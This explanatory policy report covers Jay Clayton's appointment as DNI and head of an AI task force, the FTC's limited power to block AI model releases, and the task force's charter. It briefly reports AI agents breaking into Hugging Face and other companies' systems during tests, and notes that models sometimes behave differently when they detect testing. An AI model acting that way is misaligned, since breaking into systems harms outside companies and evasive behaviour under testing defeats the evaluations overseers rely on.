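Clayton studied engineering and law at the University of Pennsylvania and economics at Cambridge. He became a partner at Sullivan & Cromwell, a New York law firm with large corporate clients, where he helped lead the corporate practice and the cybersecurity group.

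From May 2017 to December 2020, Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets and what public companies must tell investors. In those years the SEC brought more than 2,300 enforcement actions, which resulted in over $10 billion in penalties and surrendered profits, according to *Jay Clayton Sworn In As Director Of National Intelligence* (2026), a press release from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

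Clayton then returned to the private sector. He told the Senate Intelligence Committee in *Post-Hearing Questions for the Record for Walter Clayton* (2026) that he chaired the board of Apollo Global Management, a large investment firm, until April 2025. He also chaired American Express's audit committee, which oversees the company's accounts and auditors. He next became US attorney for the Southern District of New York, the top federal prosecutor in Manhattan, where his office handled terrorism and espionage cases.

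The law requires a DNI to have "extensive national security expertise", and Clayton's was mostly indirect. In written answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) before his hearing, he cited those prosecutions and his SEC work on the risks of investing in Chinese companies. He conceded that he had "not directly managed intelligence activities".

### The dispute over Bill Pulte

Tulsi Gabbard resigned as director of national intelligence in May 2026. Trump wanted Bill Pulte, the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, to fill in. According to Axios' *Trump picks Jay Clayton for Director of National Intelligence*, Trump chose Pulte after Pulte promised to lay off much of the office's workforce. Lawmakers from both parties objected because Pulte had no intelligence experience and had been willing to investigate Trump's political adversaries.

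The intelligence agencies badly wanted Congress to renew Section 702, a law that lets them collect the communications of foreigners abroad. NPR's *Trump names Jay Clayton to serve as director of national intelligence* (2026) reports that the backlash against Pulte doomed that effort. On June 11 the House rejected a short extension by 198 votes to 218, and Trump nominated Clayton the same day. PBS's *Senate holds confirmation hearing for Jay Clayton despite Trump pressure to delay* says resistance to Pulte forced Trump to act. An administration official told Axios that CIA Director John Ratcliffe had recommended Clayton.

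Trump still made Pulte acting director, and had Clayton's June hearing canceled while he pressed the Senate to confirm a new US attorney for Manhattan first. The hearing took place on July 15. Warner, the committee's top Democrat, had called Clayton "very qualified" in June, but the committee approved him 9 to 8 along party lines, according to The Record's *DNI nominee Clayton wins Senate panel's approval* (2026). The full Senate confirmed him in late July, and he took office on August 3.

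### What Clayton had said about AI

Clayton's prepared statement for the July hearing did not mention AI, but he discussed it in answering questions. "AI is not only an opportunity, but a threat," he told the senators, according to *Trump's DNI pick Jay Clayton pitches financal background* (2026). He worried that adversaries could use it to speed up hacking and influence campaigns. He also defended limits on exports of advanced chips, saying, "We wouldn't be restricting those chips if it were just a commercial issue."

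His written answers were more detailed, and mostly about how the intelligence agencies should use AI themselves. He expected it to help analysts sort large amounts of data and spot patterns, and thought it could speed up declassification. But he warned that AI tools can make things up or give users "a false sense of confidence" unless someone tests them rigorously and keeps evaluating them. He promised the Senate Intelligence Committee a robust testing regime for the agencies' AI, particularly where a model's output would be the main basis for decisions that affect privacy, civil liberties or people's lives.

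Clayton said much less about American AI companies. He agreed not to retaliate against AI providers for their political views, "consistent with applicable law and policy". He also promised to work with the committee to stop adversaries from using advanced models against the United States. These answers don't show whether he thought companies should have to test models before releasing them. He made his clearest statement on how companies should develop AI at the end of September, when he rejected a coordinated slowdown.

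### Stated and likely reasons

In the Associated Press account of Trump's October 4 post, Trump explained what the task force was for but not why he had picked Clayton to lead it.

Trump and his allies had said more about why they wanted Clayton as DNI. Trump cited his reputation among lawyers, and Senate Majority Leader John Thune called him "an incredibly competent manager". Clayton stressed his experience of running large organizations. None of these reasons is about AI, though some also apply to leading the task force, which has to get several agencies to work together.

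Other likely reasons are inferences from Clayton's record. Trust probably mattered most, since Trump had already chosen Clayton for the SEC in his first term and for two senior jobs in his second. Clayton also agreed with Trump about the slowdown, the most contentious question in AI policy that month, and had avoided contradicting him in public. The Record's *Trump's DNI pick grilled about election security, voter fraud* (2026) describes how, at his hearing, Clayton resisted taking firm stands on election questions where a clear answer could have offended the president.

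Clayton's experience with audits may also have helped. The accord relies on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, and he had dealt with all three as a regulator and as a company director.

Clayton's access to classified intelligence is a weaker explanation, because Vance and Hegseth have access too. It does make him better placed than an outside expert. A DNI can read classified reports on how other countries use AI, and the June order classified the government's process for measuring models' hacking ability.

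### What a DNI may lawfully do

Congress created the post in 2004, after the commission on the September 11 attacks found that intelligence agencies had failed to share what they knew. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* describes the aim as unifying the agencies under one head.

The DNI advises the president on intelligence, leads the 18 organizations of the intelligence community, and oversees their shared budget, the National Intelligence Program. Clayton can therefore tell them to pay more attention to foreign AI projects, steer money toward that work, and ask for a joint assessment of, for example, how close China is to matching American models. He can share warnings about foreign hackers with AI companies, within the rules on classified information. He also sets policy on security clearances across the government, which could make it easier to bring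 AI experts into classified work.

Clayton's control is limited even within the intelligence community. Most of the agencies belong to departments run by their own secretaries. Clayton told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the DNI shares responsibility for the NSA with the defense secretary and does not have "direct operational control" of the CIA's covert actions. The NSA matters most here because the June order lets its director decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Clayton can influence the NSA's budget and priorities, but the order does not give him that decision.

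The DNI has no regulatory power over private companies. Clayton cannot license a model, inspect a lab or fine a company, and the title of AI czar does not give him those powers.

If the agencies learned that Chinese hackers had stolen a model from an American lab, Clayton could warn the lab, brief Trump and make sure the FBI had the intelligence. He could not order the lab to improve its security or to stop training its next model. His intelligence job would give him even less to do if a lab's model broke into another company's systems by itself, with no foreign power involved, as happened in several of the summer's incidents.

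### Objections to the choice

The most obvious objection to choosing Clayton is that he is not an AI expert. His engineering degree and cybersecurity practice gave him some technical background, but neither gave him experience building or testing frontier models. The best reply is that a chair can rely on specialists, such as those at the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing center. That answers the objection only if Clayton consults them, and the published lists of members included nobody from Commerce.

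Clayton's own office may be less help than it once was, because Gabbard abolished its Strategic Futures Group, which studied long-term trends, including those in technology. Asked in writing whether he would reverse that decision, he told the Senate Intelligence Committee only that he would keep reviewing how well the office worked.

Clayton also has two demanding jobs. In July he said the issues awaiting him as DNI included American forces in action in the Gulf, threats to critical infrastructure, and the lapse of Section 702. He had also promised to review the size and structure of his office, and the November elections needed protection from foreign interference. Nobody could give all of this full attention and also write a serious report on AI in 120 days. Clayton can delegate, and he has three vice chairs. But an official told Axios in June that Trump wanted to leave him with a "scaled-back"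 office, so he may have fewer people to delegate to.

A more serious concern is that an intelligence chief now has a leading role in domestic technology policy. Congress has tried to keep foreign intelligence and domestic policing apart, even while making the agencies share more information. For example, it excluded purely domestic terrorism from the work of the National Counterterrorism Center, which is part of the DNI's office. Clayton accepted the general distinction in his written answers, saying that intelligence agencies may pass on leads with a foreign connection but that domestic enforcement is a job for law enforcement. As AI czar, he can also say that he is only advising the president, as Sacks did.

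But the two roles could still get mixed up. Tom Cotton, the committee's Republican chairman, asked Clayton about reports that China, Russia and Iran were inflaming opposition to American data centers. Clayton said he did not know whether the agencies had any intelligence on this, but he promised to direct them to monitor "agents of foreign propaganda". Foreign governments may well be stirring up this opposition, and finding out is a proper job for the agencies. However, Clayton now also leads a task force that wants America to stay ahead in AI, which requires data centers. He would have to be careful not to treat ordinary Americans' objections to a local project as a foreign operation.

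Intelligence about China poses a similar problem. One of the main arguments against slowing down is that China would catch up, and the agencies Clayton leads assess how likely that is. He had publicly taken a side before the task force started work. In July he told the Senate Intelligence Committee that a DNI should never substitute his own assessment for that of career analysts, and agreed to notify Congress if it happened. That commitment is useful, but it would not stop him from choosing which assessments to emphasize in the task force's report.

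The other worry is that putting an intelligence chief in charge could make oversight of AI models more secretive, because much of what he reads is classified and his staff are used to working in private. On August 4, Warner and four other Democratic senators had already pressed the administration over its "opaque" standards for judging a model's national security risk (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

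Clayton's answers in July were fairly encouraging on this point. He agreed that the government classifies too much and said he wanted "vigorous data sharing" with companies about foreign cyber threats. But a company can receive a classified warning without its customers hearing of it. The public would learn more only if he also declassified some of the evidence or published test results in a form that did not help attackers.

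### How far AI safety resembles securities regulation

The SEC lets companies sell shares in a risky business as long as they tell investors the truth about it, and it does not decide whether the business is a good investment. This approach is an attractive precedent for an administration that opposes licensing AI models, because it offers a way to oversee companies without approving their products in advance.

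The system depends on several checks. Public companies must publish regular financial reports and disclose certain major events, usually within four business days. Since 2023 these events have included serious cybersecurity incidents, for which the deadline runs from when the company decides that the incident matters to investors. Public companies must also have internal controls and outside audits, much like those in the accord. A typical control stops one employee from both approving and making a payment. At larger companies, the auditor checks the controls as well as the accounts.

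All of this has legal force. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 despite having a prestigious auditor, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Chief executives now must personally certify their companies' financial reports and can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. The act also created a board to inspect auditors, because the companies they audit pay their fees.

Clayton worked on this last problem as SEC chairman, when many Chinese companies sold shares in the United States but China kept American inspectors from examining their auditors' work. He helped Kennedy, who would later write the AI "kill switch" bill, and Senator Chris Van Hollen with the details of the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. That 2020 law bans trading in a company's shares if inspectors cannot examine its auditor for several years in a row. By contrast, nobody inspects the auditors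 that AI companies choose under the accord.

Congress could fix that with a similar law. Other differences would be harder to fix.

AI auditors have much less to check against than financial auditors, who can compare a company's reported cash with its bank's records. No such record exists for a model's safety, so an auditor has to infer it from tests, and models sometimes behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. An audit could still catch a company that skipped its own safety checks or gave too many employees access to a model, but it would be much weaker evidence that the model itself will behave well.

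Disclosure also protects investors better than it would protect the public from AI. An investor who reads about a risk can sell the shares or demand a lower price. If a lab disclosed that its new model could help someone attack a hospital's computers, the hospital's patients would have no similar way to protect themselves, and publishing the details could help the attacker. So some of the most important disclosures would have to go to the government or to the likely victims, and the government would need the power to act on them.

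Finally, financial regulators can often repair some of the damage afterward. During Clayton's time as chairman, the SEC returned more than $3 billion to harmed investors, according to ODNI. Money is a poor remedy for an engineered disease or a long power grid failure, so checks on the worst AI risks have to work before the harm happens. The SEC can already act against a company that misleads investors about the safety of its models, but securities law is meant to protect those investors, who may not be the people the models hurt.

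## Can the FTC stop an AI model before release?

Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the task force has no statutory authority. But Ferguson, one of its vice chairs, runs the FTC, which is the best placed of the agencies on the task force to take an AI company to court.

The FTC cannot block a release on its own. It can ask a federal judge to do so, but would probably succeed only with strong evidence that the model was about to hurt people or that the company was misleading its customers.

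*The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that Ferguson has echoed other administration figures and AI executives in saying that companies shouldn't release unsafe systems. Whether the FTC can stop them from doing so depends on the powers Congress gave it.

### What counts as unfair or deceptive

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The FTC generally doesn't have to prove that a company meant any harm, which is useful when an AI agent does something its developer never asked for. Hacking laws fit such cases less well because the main one, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires a person to access a computer intentionally. Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* describes Senate testimony in which Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm argued that hacking laws are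 poorly equipped to deal with autonomous agents.

Under a test that Congress wrote into the statute in 1994, the FTC can call a practice unfair only if all of the following are true:

- It causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to.
- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
- Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

The FTC would have the most trouble showing that a model nobody has used yet is "likely" to cause harm. A model that helped someone make a biological weapon could do enormous harm, but the chance that any particular release leads to an attack may be small. In 2016, in a data security case against LabMD, a medical laboratory, the FTC said a practice could be unfair if the possible injury was large enough, even if it was improbable. A federal appeals court in Atlanta was skeptical. It put the FTC's order on hold that year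 and wrote that it did not read "likely" to include "something that has a low likelihood".

If other courts agree, the FTC would find it hardest to block a model over the risk of a rare catastrophe, which is the main reason many people want to stop models before release. It would have an easier time with common harms like fraud or break-ins at small businesses.

The second condition is easier to meet, because someone whose computer a model hacks usually had no choice about it. The victims also don't have to be the company's customers. In 2010 the federal appeals court for the western states upheld an unfairness ruling against Neovi, whose online service let fraudsters create checks drawn on strangers' bank accounts.

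Deception is simpler to prove. The FTC has to show that a company said or left out something that was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about a point that matters to their choices. It doesn't have to show that anyone was hurt.

### Getting to court in time

The FTC can try a case before its own administrative judge, but that often takes a year or more. Section 13(b) of the FTC Act offers a faster route. If the FTC has reason to believe that a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law, it can ask a federal court to halt the practice while the case goes on. The court considers how likely the FTC is to win the case and weighs the harm an order would prevent against the harm it would cause.

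The leading case on "about to" is *FTC v. Shire ViroPharma*, which a federal appeals court in Philadelphia decided in 2019. The FTC accused a drug company of flooding regulators with meritless filings to keep cheaper versions of its antibiotic off the market. But the filings had stopped almost five years before the FTC sued. The FTC argued that it could sue a company that had broken the law once and was reasonably likely to do so again. The court held instead that Section 13(b) covers only violations that are happening or impending.

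The court did not set a number of days, but a release scheduled for the following week would surely count as impending. Under the ruling, the FTC would have more trouble stopping a model that was still in training and had no release date. It would also find it hard to use Section 13(b) over one of the summer's hacking incidents alone, unless it could show that the weak controls behind the incident were still in place. *Shire* doesn't bind courts in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. Under older rulings there, the test is whether a violation is ongoing or likely to recur, which is somewhat easier to prove.

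The Supreme Court narrowed Section 13(b) in another way in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021). For decades, lower courts had read the section as also letting the FTC recover money for victims, and one had ordered a payday lender to pay $1.27 billion. The justices unanimously ruled that the section doesn't allow this. The FTC can still seek an injunction, a court order to stop doing something, which is the power that matters before a release. But if a judge refuses to block a model and it then hurts people, the FTC has to prove more, through a slower procedure, to get them any money.

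The FTC regularly uses Section 13(b) to block mergers before they happen, but it has two advantages there that it lacks with AI models. First, companies planning a large merger must notify the government and then wait, usually for 30 days, which gives the FTC time to study the deal. No federal law requires an AI company to notify the FTC of a new model or to wait before releasing it. Second, merger law forbids deals that "may" substantially lessen competition, so the FTC can challenge a deal based on its predicted effects.

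### How approval before sale works

New drugs and AI models have opposite legal defaults, although people sometimes compare stopping a model to keeping an unsafe drug off the market. A company may not sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. To get approval, the company has to show through clinical trials that the drug is safe and effective for its intended use. If the trials are inconclusive, the drug stays off the market.

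A company may release an AI model unless the FTC finds out about a problem, sues and persuades a judge, so inconclusive evidence won't stop a release. This matters because evidence about frontier models is often inconclusive. Evaluators can show that a model did something dangerous in a test, but it is much harder to show how often it will do so in use.

The administration has not tried to build anything like the FDA's system, and the testing scheme from Trump's June order is voluntary.

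### Rytr and the FTC's other AI cases

Ferguson set out his view of the FTC's powers in a 2024 case about a much less dangerous product, Rytr's AI writing tool, which could generate fake customer reviews. The FTC, then run by Democrats, reached a settlement that barred Rytr from selling a review-writing service. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, dissented. As Zweifel-Keegan summarizes the dissent, Ferguson argued that unfairness requires proof of substantial injury that people cannot avoid. He warned that penalizing a developer because other people could misuse a general-purpose tool would stretch the agency's authority and discourage innovation.

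Trump made Ferguson chairman in January 2025. That July, the AI Action Plan directed the FTC to review its past orders and to change or drop any that unduly burdened AI innovation. In December, the agency canceled the Rytr order, concluding that the original case had not met the requirements of Section 5.

A lab trying to keep the FTC from blocking its model would quote all of this back to the agency. A frontier model is also a general-purpose tool, and before release it has not hurt any consumers.

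Most of the FTC's other AI cases have been about companies exaggerating what their products could do. In 2024 it acted against DoNotPay, which sold a self-described "robot lawyer". In 2025 it accused Workado of advertising a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when a test put the figure at 53% for general content. These are ordinary false advertising cases, and Ferguson has been willing to bring them. *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that he told senators in April that the agency would pursue deceptive AI claims and AI-assisted fraud but should not become an overarching regulator of the technology. The agency's written statement for the same hearing, *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (FTC, 2026), describes it as a "cop on the beat".

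The closest precedent for taking an AI system out of use is probably the FTC's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. The FTC alleged that the company's facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, and in 2023 Rite Aid agreed not to use such technology for security in its stores for five years. The case shows that the FTC can bring an unfairness claim over a badly tested AI system. But Rite Aid had already used the system for years, and staff had followed or accused customers because of it. The company also settled, so no judge ruled on the unfairness claim.

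The agency under Ferguson has also proposed a broad reading of deception. On July 1, 2026, it published a draft policy statement that Trump had requested the previous December. In it, the FTC said that companies that "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with state AI laws risk deceiving consumers, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. Fentonmiller (2026) objected in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* that the draft identified no false advertisement or deceived consumer. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argued in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth".

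Ferguson has read unfairness narrowly and deception broadly, so the FTC is much more likely to bring a case over a lab's false statements than over the danger of its model.

### The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

The summer's incidents led Ferguson to shift somewhat from his position in the Rytr case. Zweifel-Keegan points in particular to one in which agents that OpenAI had not properly contained hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. At a Reuters event on September 25, Ferguson said it was not the time for new laws but that companies were responsible for what their agents did. He rejected talk of agents as if they were people. "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," he said, nobody would ask what to do about the tool.

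This is compatible with the Rytr dissent. In that case, customers would have posted the fake reviews, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during the company's own tests, and a developer has a weaker excuse when nobody else misused its product.

The FTC opened an investigation that summer and confirmed it on September 30, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. A senior FTC official called it industry-wide, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Zweifel-Keegan writes that it also covers METR, which evaluates frontier models for dangerous abilities.

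On October 14, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are subpoenas it can issue before any lawsuit. Curi reported that each ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. An agency spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The request for marketing material fits a deception case, since the FTC would need to compare what the companies told the public with what they knew. A group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI the same day on similar grounds, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about its chatbot's safety.

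On October 26, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The company was pitching investors that day on its plan to sell shares to the public, and it said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) says the demand appeared to confirm a warning in Anthropic's filing for the share sale that the government was likely to keep giving it disproportionate scrutiny. The evidence for that is thin, because the agency said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, though it did not name them.

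None of these steps prevents either company from releasing a model, but they give the FTC documents it would need to ask a court to block a release. In a June interview with MLex (2026), a news service that covers regulators, Ferguson said that if he had enough evidence to sue a company, he would do so even if it had not yet answered a demand. He acknowledged that a federal accusation is "a grave matter".

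### A hypothetical: the model that failed its audit

Suppose a lab is five days from releasing a new model. Its outside auditor has found that users can bypass the safeguards against hacking in an hour, and that the model can then break into the networks of many small companies. The chief executive decides to release it anyway and fix the safeguards later.

To stop a release, the FTC first has to learn of a problem with the model. The accord doesn't require the lab to publish its audit or send it to the government, so the agency would probably depend on a whistleblower or the auditor. A new demand for documents would take too long, since companies normally get weeks to answer one.

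Ferguson would then need a court order to make the lab wait. The commissioners would have to vote to sue, and the agency's lawyers would ask a federal judge for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can rule on within a day or two. These orders usually last about two weeks if the judge has not yet heard the other side. A longer halt would require a hearing on a preliminary injunction, with evidence and experts from both sides. If the FTC planned to try the case before its own administrative judge, it would also have to file a formal complaint there within at most 20 days, or the court's order would lapse.

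The failed audit would not be enough to decide the case. Auditors under the accord check whether a company's controls are working as intended, while the judge would need to know whether releasing the model is likely to cause substantial injury. The FTC would have to show that the failed controls make such injury likely. For example, it could present an expert who had used the model to break into copies of typical small-business networks, and records of criminals breaking into real ones with weaker models.

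The lab would have some good replies. It could say that criminals can already get similar help from other models, that it watches for suspicious users and bans them, and that the new model would benefit millions of people. It could also cite the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Starbucks v. McKinney*, which made it harder for the federal labor board to get injunctions, and ask the judge to hold the FTC to the same stricter test.

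The FTC's best response would be to ask only for a delay until the auditor confirmed that the lab had fixed the safeguards. The judge would then mainly have to weigh the benefit of getting the model a few weeks earlier, rather than everything the model could do for people, as with a ban. A narrow request would also avoid the problem with the LabMD order, which the appeals court threw out in 2018 because it told the company to make its security reasonable without specifying how.

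On these facts, the FTC would have a decent chance of winning a short delay. Its odds would be much worse if the auditor were worried about a small chance of catastrophe, or if the audit found only that the lab had skipped some of its own procedures.

### If the lab had promised to pass

Now suppose the lab's website tells customers that it never releases a model that has failed an independent audit. The FTC can add a charge of deception, which doesn't require it to predict what the model will do. It has to show that the lab made the promise, that reasonable customers would take it seriously and care about it, and that the lab is about to break it. The website and the audit would prove most of that. The FTC has brought similar cases since the late 1990s against companies that broke their privacy promises.

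But the lab could comply with deception law without making the model any safer. It could take down the promise, tell customers plainly that the new model had failed its audit, and release it. The FTC could object that people had already bought subscriptions because of the promise, and a judge might order a pause so that those customers could cancel, or refunds in a later case. A judge is unlikely to block the release indefinitely on this ground. Bad publicity might do more to deter the release, since few companies would want to announce a failed audit to escape a lawsuit.

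Breaking the White House accord could lead to the same kind of case. Zweifel-Keegan argues that the FTC can enforce commitments like it, which is probably true of the clearest ones. If a company told the public that an independent auditor checks its controls but never hired one, the FTC would have a strong case. Promises of "robust" controls are much harder to enforce, because the company can say it thought its controls were robust. The accord also contains no promise to pass an audit before releasing a model, so the lab in the hypothetical might not have broken it by releasing one. For the FTC to enforce that promise, the lab would have to make it separately.

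The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it can put the company under an order. Each violation of that order can then cost the company more than $50,000. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle claims that it had broken an earlier FTC privacy order.

### Objections that better evidence would not remove

A lab could also argue that blocking a model violates the First Amendment. Fentonmiller, criticizing the July draft, cited a Supreme Court decision that video games get full constitutional protection as speech, and courts could extend that reasoning to what a chatbot writes. Judges are especially reluctant to stop speech before anyone has heard it. The argument is fairly strong if the FTC objects to a model's opinions and much weaker if it objects to the model's ability to break into computers, so the FTC would be better off basing its case on hacking.

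The FTC could act against hacks that happen during testing, like the summer's, only by arguing that careless testing is an unfair practice. Its investigation may lead to that argument. But the FTC would also have to identify injured consumers, and a court might not count a company like Hugging Face as one.

Lina Khan chaired the FTC when it brought the Rytr case and generally took a broad view of its powers. In ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026), she called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" and urged Congress to help regulate AI. The senators who drafted a bill in September to let the government block unsafe models presumably also thought existing law was not enough.

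### Who decides whether the FTC sues

Congress designed the FTC to be partly independent of the president. It has up to five commissioners, with no more than three from one party, and the statute lets a president remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump fired both Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these grounds. Slaughter sued, and in September 2025 the Supreme Court let her removal take effect while it considered the case, *Trump v. Slaughter*. In April 2026 Democratic senators were still pressing the agency's Republican leaders on their independence (Lima-Strong, 2026, *Senators Press FTC Members on Independence from Trump at Hearing*).

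Ferguson has shown little sign of wanting to act independently on AI. Trump signed an order in February 2025 that bars agencies, including the FTC, from taking legal positions that contradict the president's or the attorney general's. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, September 2026) quoted Ferguson as saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that want both new regulations and permission to coordinate with rivals. He called this his personal opinion and noted that Trump would set federal AI policy.

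An FTC that follows the president could move quickly against a lab if Trump wanted a model stopped, and would probably do nothing otherwise. A judge would still have to agree to stop the model, and might be more skeptical if the company had quarreled with the White House.

The administration can also avoid the courts by asking a company to slow a release. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer, because of security concerns. A company can refuse such a request, but one that depends on the government for contracts and goodwill has good reasons to agree.

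## October 15, 2026: the charter and the 120-day report

The task force held its first official meeting in Washington on October 15, the day after the FTC sent its subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. It adopted its charter, divided up the work, and agreed to ask PCAST, the president's outside council of science and technology advisers, to study AI's risks.

### Who does what

The White House released a summary of the meeting that night, and Clayton added details on CNBC the next morning. Reuters' *US’s AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026) has the fullest list of assignments:

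- Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, lead a working group on carrying out the White House accord.
- Michael leads a committee on reporting and response, which will develop the early-warning protocol for labs.
- Kupor leads a committee on critical infrastructure.
- Ferguson leads a committee on law enforcement and responsibility.
- Sacks leads the risk study.
- The Labor Department receives reports on how AI affects workers and the economy.

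Clayton also told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing involving AI.

Sacks now leads the risk study and Michael handles incident reports, so two of the jobs most concerned with risk went to people who are wary of regulating AI. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, reported that Bessent and Wiles had worked behind the scenes for some oversight, including the voluntary reviews of new models. Sacks and Michael worried more that the government would slow development or that new rules would reduce competition. Neither Bessent nor Wiles has a job on the list. Michael may still do his job well, since someone who dislikes regulation can want to know about hacks. But his committee and Sacks's study will supply much of the evidence on whether AI needs new rules.

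The meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) attributes this to Bloomberg, which cited a White House account. This is weak evidence about what the task force will recommend, because a first meeting spent dividing up work would probably not have reached legislation anyway. Kupor's interview with Curi is stronger evidence. He said the worst mistake would be to build a regulatory scheme on "a static set of knowledge", and that such a scheme could have unintended consequences.

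### What the charter covers

The White House does not appear to have published the charter. The Wall Street Journal saw a version before the task force adopted it, so the final text may differ. Other outlets have repeated parts of the Journal's story. The fullest of these accounts is Lrytas' *WSJ* (2026), a Lithuanian news site's version of an AFP story.

The task force has to report on AI's risks, its opportunities, and what the federal government should be responsible for. The hardest of these is the government's role, which could be to test every frontier model itself, check the work of the companies' outside auditors, or step in only after something goes wrong. The task force might also have to decide what to leave to the states, whose AI laws the administration has been fighting since 2025.

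Kupor suggested to Curi that the group might divide AI regulation among agencies, though he thought it was too early to know. That would suit AI products with a specific use, because bank regulators, for example, already understand lending, and the FDA understands medical devices. It would work less well for a frontier model that can do thousands of things, because no agency would clearly be in charge of the model itself.

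The charter also calls for plans to respond to the threats that AI poses to society. As Lrytas reports it, the clause is not limited to foreign adversaries, so the plans could cover criminals, and accidents like the summer's break-ins. A useful plan would settle practical questions in advance, such as which agency calls the lab if hackers use an American model to shut down a hospital's computers, who asks the lab to cut off the hackers' accounts, and who helps the hospital.

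The same clause commits the task force to preventing "overregulation" and "regulatory capture" that would stifle innovation and competition. Regulatory capture means an industry steers the rules meant to restrain it. A large lab might, for instance, support expensive safety requirements because smaller rivals can't afford them. Sacks accused Anthropic of this kind of strategy in October 2025.

Finally, the task force will recommend how the government can respond better under its existing authority. This is the narrowest part of the charter because it focuses on current law. Under the reported wording, members could also request new powers, but they aren't asked to.

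### Where the aims conflict

A plan for AI threats could easily recommend acting before a company releases a model. That would require mandatory tests, which some members would call overregulation. The reported clauses don't define overregulation or specify how large a risk must be to justify a rule, so Bessent and Sacks could each cite the same sentence in support of their views.

Clayton argues that leading the race helps reduce the danger. He told the Journal that falling behind would expose Americans to more known and unknown threats, especially from adversaries, and that a country in the lead can fight those threats better. This argument is reasonable when applied to China but much weaker for accidents inside American labs, where racing leaves less time for testing.

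The charter's warning about capture is also hard to reconcile with the administration's reliance on self-policing. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's former chief AI officer, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that nobody will trust the six companies that signed the accord if they define safety, choose the measurements and pick the judges. Their agreement to set standards together could give them all three roles.

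Kupor and other officials have a partial reply. They told Curi that outside audits and direct reports to company boards have serious consequences under securities law, comparable to those of ordinary government oversight. Directors who received a bad audit and told investors all was well would be taking a big legal risk, but a company could warn its investors and release the model anyway.

Deciding what the government is responsible for also conflicts with relying on its existing powers. For example, the task force may find that the government should stop dangerous releases, but the FTC cannot do that without a judge's order. The task force should then recommend a new law.

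### When the report is due

The 120-day deadline is February 1, 2027, if counted from Trump's announcement on October 4, or February 12 if counted from the adoption of the charter on October 15.

The White House seems to count the 120 days from October 15. According to Reuters, the White House summary of the meeting said the task force was formally establishing the group for 120 days. Gold and Stan also count from the charter's adoption. February 12 is therefore the better estimate, but the summary gave no calendar date, so it is not an announced deadline.

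The wording also leaves unclear whether the task force continues after 120 days. If that is its lifespan and not just its reporting deadline, it will dissolve around the time it reports. Someone else would have to carry out its recommendations and continue the work on the accord, which has no end date. Trump could easily extend the group, but he had not said whether he would.

120 days is short for questions this broad. Kupor told Curi that the group was not trying to write a "Ph.D. dissertation". The PCAST study has even less time, because it won't have much influence unless it arrives before the task force finishes its report.

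### The three parts of the PCAST study

According to Gold, PCAST will evaluate three areas of risk: hacking and the protection of critical infrastructure; biosecurity and dual-use applications of AI; and how well companies control their models and who is responsible for what the models do. The announcement did not include detailed questions about these broad areas, but it is fairly clear what a good study of each would need to examine.

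**Cybersecurity and critical infrastructure.** PCAST would have to work out whether models that find and exploit software flaws help attackers more than defenders. A company can use the same models to find its own flaws, but this helps only if it can fix them in time. A large bank usually can, but a small water utility may run its pumps on old equipment that it can't easily update or switch off. The answer may therefore differ a lot between industries, and an average would not be very useful. Some of the best evidence probably comes from the classified tests under Trump's June order, whose results only people with security clearances can read.

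**Biosecurity and dual-use applications.** "Dual-use" technology can be used for good or harm. A model that helps a scientist design a vaccine might also help someone make a virus more dangerous. The risk depends mostly on how much the model adds to what a person could do with textbooks and a search engine. Researchers can estimate this by giving the same harmless laboratory tasks to people with and without the model, though nobody can safely test the worst case. PCAST would also need to look at protections outside the model, such as whether companies that make DNA to order check for dangerous sequences.

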